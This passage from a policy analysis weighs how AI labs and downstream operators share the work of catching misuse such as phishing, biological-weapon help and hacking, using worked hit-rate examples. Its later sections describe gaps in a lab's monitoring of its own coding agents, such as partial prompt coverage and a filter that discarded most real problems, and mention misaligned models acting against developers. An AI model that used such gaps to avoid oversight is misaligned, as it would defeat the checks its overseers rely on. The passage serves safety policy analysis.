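Here a is the lab's hit rate and r is the operators' hit rate on cases the lab has missed. Operators' hit rate on all misuse can be a poor guide to r. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those the monitor missed. If operators' hit rate fell by the same proportion, r would be about 11%. With a lab hit rate of 90%, about 9% of misuse would then get through.

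Operators could also do better on the misuse the lab misses than on other cases, because they have different evidence. Suppose the lab misses 100 of 1,000 attempts, and operators catch 60 of those and 240 of the other 900. Their overall hit rate is still 30%, but only 4% of misuse gets past both. This advantage is most plausible for fraud that looks innocent in a prompt but later produces complaints.

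Labs and operators may also each become less careful because they expect the other to catch misuse. If operators hear that the lab has an excellent monitor, they may stop paying for abuse analysts, and the lab probably won't find out.

### A scam can stop halfway

Detecting a scam late is still useful. Suppose fraudsters plan 100 phishing campaigns on website builders, and each would trick 100 people a day for ten days. Suppose also that operators stop 30% of the campaigns that get past the lab, each after two days.

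If the lab blocks 90 of 100 campaigns, ten go online. Operators stop three of them after 200 victims each, and the other seven trick 1,000 people each, for a total of 7,600 victims. If the lab blocks only 80 and operators still stop 30% of the rest, the total doubles to 15,200. To bring it back to 7,600, operators would have to stop about 78% of the 20 remaining campaigns within two days, or about 65% within half a day.

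A real lab may block far fewer than 90% of phishing pages, because a fraudster's request can look the same as a bank designer's. If it blocked only 40 of the 100 campaigns, operators with the same 30% hit rate would save 14,400 people, compared with 2,400 when the lab blocks 90. So operators can do the most good against the kinds of fraud that labs are worst at recognising.

This supports giving operators a duty to deal with scams, including a way for strangers to complain and a deadline for taking down a confirmed phishing page. The lab would still block the fraud it could recognise. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists scams among the seven areas in which its investigators had disrupted misuse, so labs can also help stop them.

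### Biological weapons leave less room for misses

Now suppose that ten people seriously try to get an agent's help with a biological weapon over several years, and that the hit rates are the same as before.

| Lab's hit rate | Operators' hit rate on the lab's misses | Chance that at least one person gets help |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 52% |
| 90% | 0% | 65% |
| 80% | 30% | 78% |
| 80% | 0% | 89% |

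Someone who gets help from a model may still fail to build a weapon. In an Anthropic trial, people used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and every plan contained critical errors. But Claude Opus 4 is a 2025 model, and newer models have more knowledge. A successful attack could kill so many people that even a small chance of one matters.

To keep the chance that anyone gets help below 5%, a lab working alone would have to catch about 99.5% of attempts. If operators independently caught 30% of the attempts the lab missed, the lab would still have to catch about 99.3%, so their help would barely lower the catch rate it needs.

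Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an alert employee of the operator might notice and interrupt the work before it is finished. But Anthropic hasn't ruled out that someone could get a useful plan in one session. An operator also can't take back an answer the way it can take down a web page.

Few operators have staff who could judge whether a request for scientific help is dangerous. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed research aimed to alter how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, but a support worker at a company that sells writing software might have seen only a scientist asking for help with a grant.

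For this kind of harm, a lab should set its safeguards as if operators catch nothing. Operators can still help by checking that a customer works where they say they do, and by telling the lab if the check turns up anything suspicious.

Responsibility for stopping hacking is harder to divide between labs and operators. Some attacks take only two or three hours, so only the lab's real-time monitor may be fast enough to stop them. But others last for weeks, and an operator that runs the agent's tools can see which systems the agent is trying to enter. The lab should probably plan as if operators will miss the fast attacks, but still require them to keep logs and be able to stop an agent immediately.

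### What if labs' monitoring is weak too?

An operator could reply that labs aren't such reliable watchers themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence on a related problem, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards.

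The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it was published without redactions.

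The review covers models that misbehave rather than customers who misuse them, so it can't show what share of phishing or weapons requests Anthropic misses. The monitoring it covers also differs from the real-time monitors that check customers' requests about biology. Still, the review is a reason to doubt a lab's confidence in its own monitoring when outsiders can't test that monitoring.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of agents. One monitor checks only a quarter of the prompts and answers in which a common type of coding agent might take an important action. A further filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Labs, like operators, can therefore miss many real problems when they filter out false alarms.

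Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is also cautious about use outside the company. It rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models as less likely when customers use them than when Anthropic's own staff do. But it describes the harm from customer use as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", while it describes several internal threats as "likely to be mitigated".

Operators are more valuable when a lab's monitoring is weak, even though they are no better at catching misuse. Suppose the lab in the earlier example thinks it catches 90% of misuse but really catches 70%. If operators independently catch 30% of what the lab misses, they stop 9% of all misuse, not the 3% the lab would expect. The lab therefore has good reason to send operators clearer warnings and pay for some of their training. But 21% of misuse still gets through, three times as much as the lab expects, so it has even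 less room to relax its own safeguards.

Before a lab relaxes its safeguards for a particular harm, it should measure how often operators catch misuse that the lab itself misses, and how quickly. The trial proposed earlier could measure this if some of the planted cases were ones the lab's monitor had failed to flag.
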